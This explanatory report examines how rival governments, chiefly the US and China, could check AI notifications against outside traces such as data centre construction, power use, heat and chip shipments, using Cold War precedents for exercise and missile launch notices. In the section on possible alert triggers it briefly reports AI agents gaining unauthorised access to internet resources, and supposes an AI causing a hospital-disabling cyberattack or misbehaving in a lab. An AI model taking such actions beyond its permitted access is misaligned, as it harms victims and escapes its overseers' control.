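# Checking AI notifications against outside evidence: data centres, power, heat and chip shipments

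## What is notified, and what checking it means

A notification is a message in which one government tells another that a specified event has happened or will happen. Governments send notifications about missile launches, large military exercises and nuclear accidents, and since September 2026 the United States and China have been setting up a channel for incidents that involve artificial intelligence (AI). The receiving government has to decide how far to believe a notification. Its rival may have reasons to distort the truth, so it will want evidence from other sources.

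Diplomats class notification as a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals without limiting their forces. A state that announces a missile test gives up no missiles, but a neighbour that sees the launch on radar already knows a test was due and is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The announcements won't reassure a neighbour that suspects they are false or cover only the harmless launches.

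In the Cold War, the two superpowers could compare such announcements with what they saw through national technical means. This is the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites, radar and signals interception, which needs no access to the other side's territory. These instruments pick up traces, meaning any physical, commercial or documentary effects of an event that an outsider can observe. A missile launch leaves a plume of hot gas. A new data centre may leave cleared land, a power line and a planning permit in a county office, and anyone with patience can find some of these, not only an intelligence service. Other AI events, such as a worrying result in a safety test, may leave no trace outside the building where they happened.

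### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Long before training one, a developer buys or rents specialised chips that carry out many calculations at once. Large developers use hundreds of thousands of them. The chips go into a data centre, a group of halls with racks, network cables and cooling equipment. A large site can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the cooling equipment has to carry outside.

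A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, which start out random. Software feeds it text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After weeks or months of this, the predictions are good. Developers usually then train the model further by having it attempt tasks, while the software adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely.

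Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation on a computer. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second at its rated peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. To reach a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand H100s would need

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days.

Training produces a file. The developer tests it for abilities and dangers, lets its own staff use it, sometimes for months, and may then release it to customers. Testing and internal use can run on hardware already in place, so the site doesn't have to change when they begin.

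Private companies do most AI work in both the United States and China, so a government that notifies a rival about a training run or an accident may be repeating what a company told it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a system, an honest government can unknowingly send a false notification or fail to report a real event. A rival that discovers the error cannot tell from the error alone whether the government lied or a company misled the government.

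### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The channel dates from a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The first talks followed in September, and China's commerce ministry described them as part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

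Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month. The American text is in a White House fact sheet of 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text came out a day later as an item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed the same wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two texts side by side.

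The two versions differ slightly. According to the fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", will hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and will open a channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, they "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the different term does not by itself change what the channel covers. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The dispute is over vocabulary, but within a day of the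 summit the two governments were giving different accounts of what they had agreed.

The omissions in both texts matter more to anyone who wants to check a notification. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. The Chinese text does not define one either. Neither text's AI passage mentions data centres, chips or training runs. On any natural reading, a government could build the world's largest data centre and train a record-breaking model in it without having to notify the other side.

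Before the summit, Stan reported, American officials proposed a narrower system of alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that the dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". A long, binding list of notifiable events therefore looks unlikely for now.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared dangers and keep each from misreading the other. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced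 models before release. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but did not explain how serious an incident must be. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

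Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he didn't say what these would be or when negotiators would draft them. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that a human being must be involved in any major military operation, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should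 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It is also a promise about conduct and doesn't require either side to tell the other anything.

Whether the exchange due in November took place depends partly on what counts as the exchange. The Korea Times had taken the phrase to refer to the Shenzhen summit, where the leaders did discuss AI. Shortly afterwards, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the online arm of the United Daily News, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a separate round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. The report shows that a date was set, but not that the meeting took place. Coverage of the summit, including VOA's from the following week, mentions no agreed trigger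 for an alert.

Outside specialists have suggested some possible triggers for a notification. Triolo told VOA that a likely one is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as agents built on OpenAI's models did at the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, and he gave the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. An agent that breaks into a foreign server but damages nothing would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. Until the governments choose a trigger, one of them could stay silent about such a break-in and claim, perhaps sincerely, that it had nothing to report.

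### The European Union's notification duty

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, a developer must notify the European Commission when the total computation used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with that much computation is capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The developer must send the notification within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Legislators included the second case because developers plan and reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they know before training ends how large the total will be.

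This is a domestic duty that a company owes to a regulator, and the regulator has powers that no rival government has. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines. If it learns of a model that a developer failed to notify, it can on its own initiative designate the model as one with systemic risk.

Even so, the duty has limits that would carry over to an agreement between states. The Commission initially depends on the developer's own estimate, since outsiders cannot work out how much FLOP went into training a model by examining the finished product. The Act also focuses on models placed on the European market, so a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use may fall outside it. Finally, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a proxy for danger, chosen because developers can calculate it. A model below the threshold might be more dangerous than one above it, but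 the developer would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of training compute.

### Accuracy and completeness

Checking a notification can mean testing whether what a government notified is true (an accuracy check) or whether the government left out something it should have notified (a completeness check).

Suppose two governments agreed to tell each other about every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of them then notified a single run, at a named site, starting on 1 March. To check the notification's accuracy, analysts in the other country can use the place and date to investigate whether the site exists, is large enough, and was drawing power that month. The answers can make the notification much more or much less believable, but they will not prove that the run took place.

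For the completeness check, the same analysts have to find out whether any other run of that size took place anywhere since the agreement began, without being told where to look. They also have to search abroad. AsiaOne reported that US export rules announced in November cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, and a run in one of those would leave traces in a third country. A government that wants to hide a run will also choose the site and timing to evade the search, whereas one that wants its notification believed has every reason to make the accuracy check easy.

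Finding nothing is weak evidence, too, unless the search was a good one. Say that a government puts the chance of an undeclared site at one in five, and that its search would find such a site half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a site exists falls only to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11,

or about one in nine. With a search that would find a site nine times in ten, the same empty result brings the chance down to about one in forty. So the analysts need to know how good their search is before they can say what its silence is worth, and they rarely have a sample of known hidden sites on which to measure it.

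Incident alerts can also be hard to check. When an AI agent breaks into a computer network in the receiving country, the victim may hold records of the intrusion, and the receiving government can compare them with the alert or notice that no alert came. But if a model misbehaves inside a laboratory in the sending country and the staff contain it, the receiving government has no victim to ask, and even the sending country's officials may not have heard of the incident.

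A long run of accurate notifications does not show that they are complete, because a government could truthfully report only what its rival was bound to see. Accurate notifications do narrow the search for what was omitted, because each site that analysts have confirmed accounts for some of the country's chips and electricity and leaves less to explain.

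## How Cold War notifications were checked by rivals' own intelligence

Before 1975 no general agreement obliged European states to announce their military exercises. When large Soviet forces began moving in Eastern Europe, Western governments had to judge from satellite photographs, radio traffic and their attachés' reports whether the movements were an exercise or preparation for an attack. Over the next fifteen years East and West agreed to announce first their larger exercises and then their long-range missile launches. Each side kept watching, and could now compare what it saw with what its rival had announced.

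### Announcing military exercises

Thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, made the first such promise in *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the closing document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). A state planning an exercise with more than 25,000 troops would notify all the others at least 21 days before it began. The notice would give the exercise's name, if any, its general purpose, the states taking part, the types and numbers of forces, the area and the expected dates. The Soviet Union, whose territory extended beyond Europe, had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers.

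The text describes these measures as voluntary and has no provision for checking them. States could invite foreign observers if they wished, and the host set the number and the conditions. An American summary from the time, held by the Ford Library, called advance notice and the exchange of observers "two modest but significant" measures, and said the smaller European countries had pressed for them.

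Governments therefore checked the notifications with their existing intelligence sources. An exercise of 25,000 troops fills railway wagons, roads and radio frequencies for days. Satellites could photograph the vehicles, listening stations could intercept radio traffic between headquarters and units, and post-war agreements gave Western liaison officers the right to travel around East Germany and observe. These sources gave good evidence of an exercise's place and date and fair evidence of its size, but they were less useful when the size was near the 25,000-troop threshold for notification. If analysts put an unannounced exercise at 27,000 troops, give or take 15%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23,000 to 31,000, so they could not show that the other side had broken its promise.

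The best-known failure under the Helsinki rules came in 1981. That August the Soviet government gave three weeks' notice of an exercise in Belorussia and the Baltic region, due to begin on 4 September, but left out its name and the number and types of troops. The exercise, Zapad-81 ("West-81"), was one of the largest the Soviet Union ever held, with about 100,000 troops by the Soviet government's later account. It coincided with the first national congress of Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, when Western governments feared a Soviet invasion of Poland. President Ronald Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress on Soviet compliance classed the incomplete notice as a violation of a political commitment.

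Anyone could see that the notice was incomplete by comparing it with the list in the Final Act. Western governments needed intelligence to estimate the number the Soviet government had left out, which was four times the threshold.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) tightened the rules after the Soviet Union accepted, late in the talks, that foreign inspectors could come onto its soil. From January 1987, member states had to give each other 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if these were organised as a division or as two or more brigades. For amphibious landings and parachute drops, the threshold was 3,000 troops. The notifying state used a standard form to list the troops from each country, the divisions, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the area with its map coordinates, and the dates of each phase. The rules now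 covered the whole of Europe, including all Soviet territory west of the Urals, where previously they had covered only a 250-kilometre strip.

Every November each state also sent the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it, or one with more than 75,000 unless it had announced the plan a year earlier still. The aim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, was to reduce the risk of a massive build-up of troops. Satellites are well suited to checking this kind of rule, because if 80,000 troops assemble for an exercise that isn't on the calendar, that is a breach whatever their commanders say they are for. Exercises that commanders sprang on their own troops were an exception. The state had to announce these only when they started, and had to invite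 observers only if they lasted longer than 72 hours.

A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection and name the area. The receiving state had to reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request, and a dispute about the reasons could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They could use their own maps, cameras and binoculars, but the host could keep them out of sensitive installations. American officers used the new right in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

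No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, so foreign teams could spend at most 144 hours a year inspecting the whole European part of the Soviet Union. They would waste that time unless someone had first worked out where to go. The Stockholm document has only one sentence on national technical means, such as satellites and listening posts, in which the states recognise that these "can play a role". In practice, they were the obvious way to choose where to inspect.

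### One missile launch, step by step

A military exercise builds up over weeks, but a ballistic missile can cross between continents in half an hour, which leaves the other side very little time to correct a misreading. The superpowers' early agreements covered launches only in part. According to the account that accompanies the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), a 1971 agreement covered only launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other side. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft, but a country could mark off an area of ocean without disclosing that a missile would land there.

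In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union extended their launch notices to cover every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Both had already drafted very similar wording for START, the larger nuclear arms treaty they were negotiating. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States proposed taking the launch notices out of START and agreeing on them separately.

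Suppose Russia plans to fire an intercontinental missile from Plesetsk, in its north-west. It launched a mobile missile from there in August 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026). Test missiles from Plesetsk usually fly nearly 6,000 kilometres to a range on the Kamchatka peninsula. At least 24 hours before the launch, a permanently staffed centre in Moscow sends its counterpart in Washington a message with the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads should land. The Washington centre passes the message to the crews who watch for missile attacks.

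When the missile's engine ignites, American satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator can detect its hot exhaust in infrared light. Within a minute or so of the missile clearing any cloud, they provide the time and place of launch and a rough heading. The engine burns for a few minutes, and then the missile coasts on a path determined almost entirely by gravity, so a brief radar measurement of its position and speed is enough to predict where it will land. The United States built a large radar on Shemya, an island off Alaska, largely to watch tests that end on Kamchatka. The warheads arrive some 20 to 25 minutes after ignition, and the crews can then compare the observed time, launch point and impact point with the notified ones.

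If all three agree, the notification was accurate. Under the agreement, a notification stays valid for four days from the date it gives, and the sender need not report a cancellation or postponement within those days, so a notified launch that never happens is not evidence of deceit. A missile that comes down well outside its announced area has probably malfunctioned, though one that heads for the receiver's territory would be an emergency regardless of any message. A launch without notification clearly breaches the agreement, and the crews have to judge it from its path alone.

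Missile launches are unusual in that the same instruments perform the completeness check. The satellites watch the whole country all the time and do not need a notification to tell them where to look. Assume that they catch 99 launches in 100, and that a government starts with a one-in-five suspicion that its rival has secretly launched a missile. If they have seen nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0025,

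or one in 400. A search that found hidden sites only half the time would have left it at one in nine.

The 1988 notification is easy to confirm partly because it contains so little information. It does not give the missile's type or payload; START I added the type in 1991, along with rules on sharing the missile's own flight data. For a submarine launch, the sender may give the launch area as a quarter of an ocean, to avoid revealing the submarine's position. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometres, four times the area of the United States, so a launch from somewhere inside it confirms almost nothing. The impact area is more useful, but the sender decides how large to make it.

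### Promises not to blind or hide

These checks depend on the satellites working and on the other side leaving things in view. The superpowers addressed both points in May 1972. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which restricted defences against missiles, says that each side will use its own national technical means to check compliance, will not interfere with the other's, and will not use deliberate concealment that impedes the check. Article V of the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, from the same SALT I negotiations and reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), has the same clauses. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credited the missile-defence treaty with setting the precedent. Until then, each government had spied from orbit without the other's acknowledged consent.

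The ban on interference covers attacks on a satellite and attempts to jam or dazzle it. The ban on concealment has more exceptions. It covers only deliberate measures that get in the way of checking that particular treaty, and it does not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so.

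Such wording was bound to cause arguments, and the missile-defence treaty set up a joint commission to hear them. In the 1970s Soviet officials complained to the commission about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during building work. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, and later made them smaller. Photographs could show the shelters but not their purpose, so a private forum for questions was useful to both sides.

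The most serious dispute concerned a very large radar that American analysts spotted in satellite photographs in the summer of 1983, under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The missile-defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help run a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

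The treaty did not oblige either side to announce a new radar, so the claim being checked was about the radar's purpose, which is normally hard to judge from above. In this case, much of the evidence was visible in the building itself. Its position and direction fitted missile warning much better than space tracking, and it looked like radars that the Soviet Union already used for warning. Reagan's 1984 report called it almost certainly a violation, and the 1985 report called it a violation without that qualification. Soviet officials kept denying it until October 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station broke the treaty.

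The admission came six years after the discovery, so good photographs did not settle the matter quickly. The discovery was also late. American analysts noticed the structure only after builders had been working on it for several years, although it was many storeys high and in the open. They could study it at leisure once they knew where to look, but first they had to search the largest country on earth to find it.

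### How much depended on intelligence

Some early arms agreements relied on intelligence alone. The superpowers tracked each other's weapons with satellites and, presumably, spies, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Later treaties added declarations of the numbers, types and locations of weapons, on-site inspections, and radar tracking of test flights. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of the widely used systems, though weaker predecessors had missed some large violations. The clearest failures were in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. International inspectors still rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites.

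There is a good case for calling intelligence the backbone of checks on missile launches, because the 1988 agreement provides for no inspectors or observers and both sides could see nearly everything it covers. The case is weaker for exercises, because satellite images can show how many tanks are present but not what task a unit has been given. The Stockholm rules helped observers learn this by requiring the host to brief them daily, show them the larger units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders. This was meant to let observers confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening", though a host could stage-manage the visit.

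Most of the 35 states had no reconnaissance satellites. A larger power might share its findings with countries such as Finland or Switzerland, but they would have to take those findings on trust. Under the Stockholm rules, they could send their own observers, and the inspecting state had to give every participant a copy of its report. This agreed access was a main source of evidence for these countries.

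A notification can also help before anybody has checked it. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that advance notice lets warning crews treat a launch as something to track. TASS is a Russian state agency, but an incident in 1995 supports his argument. Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers mistook it for an American missile fired from a submarine because Norway's advance announcement had not reached the radar crews.

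*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts how that scare encouraged Washington and Moscow to try combining their sensor data. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where Americans and Russians would work together around the clock and exchange what their warning systems had detected, including the time, heading, launch area and impact area of each missile. A second agreement would have required a message before each launch and another within 48 hours after it. Neither plan came into operation. The governments quarrelled over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and eventually gave up. Alberque and colleagues conclude that broad and intrusive schemes have tended to fail while modest, clearly defined ones have lasted. The 1988 agreement supports this conclusion, since it asks each side to reveal little beyond what the other's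 sensors would pick up a day later.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally. The treaty had provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year, and notifications, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* It had also repeated the 1972 promises not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them.

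Much of this had stopped earlier. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia ‘no longer bound’ by nuclear arms limits* (2026) reports that inspections ceased during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia froze its participation in 2023. In June of that year, the United States stopped telling Russia the status and location of its missiles and launchers, China Daily reported. In the treaty's last years, each side therefore again relied largely on its own intelligence.

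The 1988 launch agreement survives because it has no expiry date and never depended on New START. A 1989 agreement also survives, under which each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers every year. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices, and according to Alberque and colleagues it warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. The notifications are confidential, but neither side has accused the other of a breach, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that both still comply. The inference is reasonable because either side would probably see an unannounced launch, though a government can have diplomatic reasons to keep a complaint private.

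Attempts to widen the practice have gone slowly. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states proposed a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, but Russia's foreign ministry called the idea unrealistic and muddled, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen that November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This shared aim does not oblige anyone to announce anything.

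China has never made a launch-notice agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues say it objects because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. A day's warning gives a rival time to move ships and aircraft into position to watch the launch. But China notified the United States and some other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 2024.

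### Why these events could be checked

Negotiators tended to limit agreements to events they could already detect. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty agreed later that year left underground tests out. Cold War checking therefore has a good record partly because governments agreed to leave some activities unchecked.

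The notified events were large and hard to hide, such as a division on the move or a radar many storeys high. The thresholds excluded most of what satellites would have struggled to count. A notification also gave a date and a place, so the receiver knew when and where to look, and the sender had less room to explain away a discrepancy.

The events were also distinctive. Few things produce as much heat as a long-range missile, although the Norwegian rocket shows that there are exceptions. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts missile silos, which stay put and look like little else, with a fermenter that may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A photograph of the fermenter's building would not show which of these it was making.

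Finally, the general staff that supplied the facts for a notification had also ordered the exercise or launch, so it knew the date and the numbers. The state therefore could not easily blame a serious error on someone else, whereas a government relaying a company's report can blame the company.

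## Breaking a notification into claims that evidence can test

Satellites and radar can check nearly everything in a missile launch notice, but a notification about AI would probably combine things a satellite can photograph with things that exist only inside a computer. The receiver starts by splitting the notification into separate claims, because evidence that confirms one may be irrelevant to another.

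Suppose that in mid-February one government sends another this invented message, with a set of map coordinates:

> A data centre with 130 MW of capacity and 100,000 H100-equivalents has begun operating at this location. A training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP will start there on 1 March and last 100 days.

An H100-equivalent is AI computing hardware with the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The notification's figures are consistent with each other. By the manufacturer's power rating, servers holding 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, and that many chips could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at a realistic speed. But a sender who invented the whole site could also have chosen consistent figures.

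The location is the easiest claim to test, because it only requires checking whether there is a data centre at those coordinates. The size involves two claims, one about power and cooling and one about chips, since a hall with 130 MW of power and cooling equipment may still lack half its chips. The activity also involves two claims, that the site is in service and that its chips will be training a model.

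Claims with different dates need to be checked separately. In February, analysts can check whether the site is in service, but they can't yet confirm a run that starts in March and ends around 9 June, only whether the preparations fit it. The message doesn't include the model's purpose. If the sender had added that the model was for civilian use, outsiders could hardly have tested that claim, since a bank and an army can use the same model.

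Anyone who believes the whole message accepts all of this at once. Say that analysts count six claims (location, power, chips, entry into service, start of the run, size of the run) and give each a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that the entire message is accurate is then only

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement in a similar way. For the work a state declares, it separates checking how a model was made from checking whether its test results are genuine. It also includes checking what else the known data centres are doing. This matters here because the sender could truthfully announce one run and later use the same chips for another.

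### Which events leave a trace

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to look for evidence without the other side's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Some are already used in other fields. Economists, for example, have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration where the two didn't match.

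Construction gives the longest warning. A large data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, the research group Epoch AI dated the first land clearing to June 2025 and projected that the first two buildings would be operational in December 2026. For much of that time, the building could be mistaken for a warehouse because the cooling equipment and substations arrive near the end.

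Other facilities can also be mistaken for a finished data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories that never stop use large amounts of electricity at an almost constant rate, just as data centres do. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 MW, so a steady load of 130 MW does not by itself identify a data centre. Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building is a better sign of one.

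| Event | Trace outside the laboratory | Who can see it | When they can first see it | What innocent activity looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | Sales records, export licences, customs entries, large payments | Suppliers, customs and financial authorities; the public, if a company discloses the order | Months before the chips run | An order for ordinary cloud services or for resale |
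| Site clearing | Bare earth, access roads, planning permits | Anyone with satellite images or access to permits | A year or more before operation | Work on a warehouse, factory or housing estate |
| Construction | Foundations, steel frame, roof, then cooling units and generators | Anyone with satellite images | Many months before operation, though the cooling units come late | A warehouse at first, later a data centre for other computing |
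| Grid connection | Substation, power lines, utility filings | The utility, its regulator, anyone with satellite images | Usually months before operation | A connection for a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a neighbouring site |
| Operation | Steady power use, waste heat | The utility, owners of thermal satellites, intelligence agencies | Days to weeks after it begins | Cryptocurrency mining or other computing |
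| Start of a training run | A change in the rhythm of power use, perhaps in its level | Site staff, anyone with a fast meter at the site | Minutes after it begins with a meter; otherwise perhaps never | Hardware tests, smaller runs, answering users' requests |
| End of a training run | A dip in power, or nothing if the next job follows at once | Site staff, the utility | The same day with a meter; otherwise perhaps never | Maintenance, a fault, a change of workload |
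| Algorithmic discovery | Often none; sometimes a paper or patent | Colleagues, intelligence agencies with a source inside | Often only on publication | Routine research |
| Capability result, such as a high score in a test of hacking skill | No physical trace; an internal report | Staff, invited testers, intelligence agencies | On publication or through a leak | Routine testing |
| Internal use of a new model | Busy chips, perhaps faster work by the company | Staff | Often months later | Use of an older model, or service to customers |
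| Pause in training | Lower power use if the chips stand idle; none if other work replaces training | Staff, the utility | Within days if the chips stand idle | Maintenance, a fault, weak demand |
| Incident | Network logs and damage at a victim; none if staff contain it | The victim, security firms, staff | Hours to months afterwards | A human hacker or an ordinary software fault |
| Public release | The model itself | Everyone | The same day | Release of an older model under a new name |

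The events in the lower half of the table happen mostly in software, so checking them depends largely on people. Baker and colleagues would check them with whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and use satellite images as a supplement. An insider can reveal an algorithmic discovery that no sensor would detect, but the receiver then has to judge the insider's reliability as well as the claim.

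In the table for the invented message, operation and the start of a run are the hardest claims to tell apart, because a warm building is evidence of both.

### How much a hot building proves

A thermal satellite image of the site, taken at night in early March, might show the hall much warmer than its surroundings. To judge how this bears on a claim, an analyst estimates how probable the observation would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means the observation provides almost no evidence either way.

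The ratio changes the odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an operating hall would look hot in 95% of such images and an idle one in 5%. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. An analyst who starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the hall is operating and then sees a hot image now has odds of 19 to 1, which is a probability of 19 ÷ 20, or 95%.

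The same image is nearly useless for testing the claim that a training run is under way, although it is excellent evidence for the previous claim about the hall that night. The hall would look hot in 95% of images taken during a run. Without a run, other work would probably keep it nearly as hot, so we assume it would look hot in 90% of images. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability to only about 51%.

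The numbers are illustrative, but the high figure for other work is realistic. Data centres also run inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how such sites behave on the power network, training and inference need comparable amounts of power. Hour by hour, training looks like a large, steady industrial load.

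*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, gives the example of a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, analysts who look only for evidence that fits their favourite explanation can collect plenty of it without noticing that it fits the other explanations equally well.

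The hardest number to choose is usually the probability of the observation if the claim is false, because a claim can be false in several ways. Without a training run, the hall might be idle or busy with inference. Choosing 90% means assuming it would almost certainly be busy. An analyst who thought idle and busy equally likely would expect a hot image half the time, so the ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, which would raise a 50% probability to 66%. Nearly all of that increase comes from ruling out an idle hall, and the image still can't distinguish training from inference.

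A cold hall would be more useful evidence. With the original figures, the hall has a 5% chance of being cold during a run and a 10% chance without one, so finding it cold lowers the probability of a run from one in two to one in three. It lowers the probability that the hall is operating from one in two to one in twenty. In his chapter on the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises analysts to look for evidence that could disprove an explanation, because one observation that conflicts with it can outweigh many that fit.

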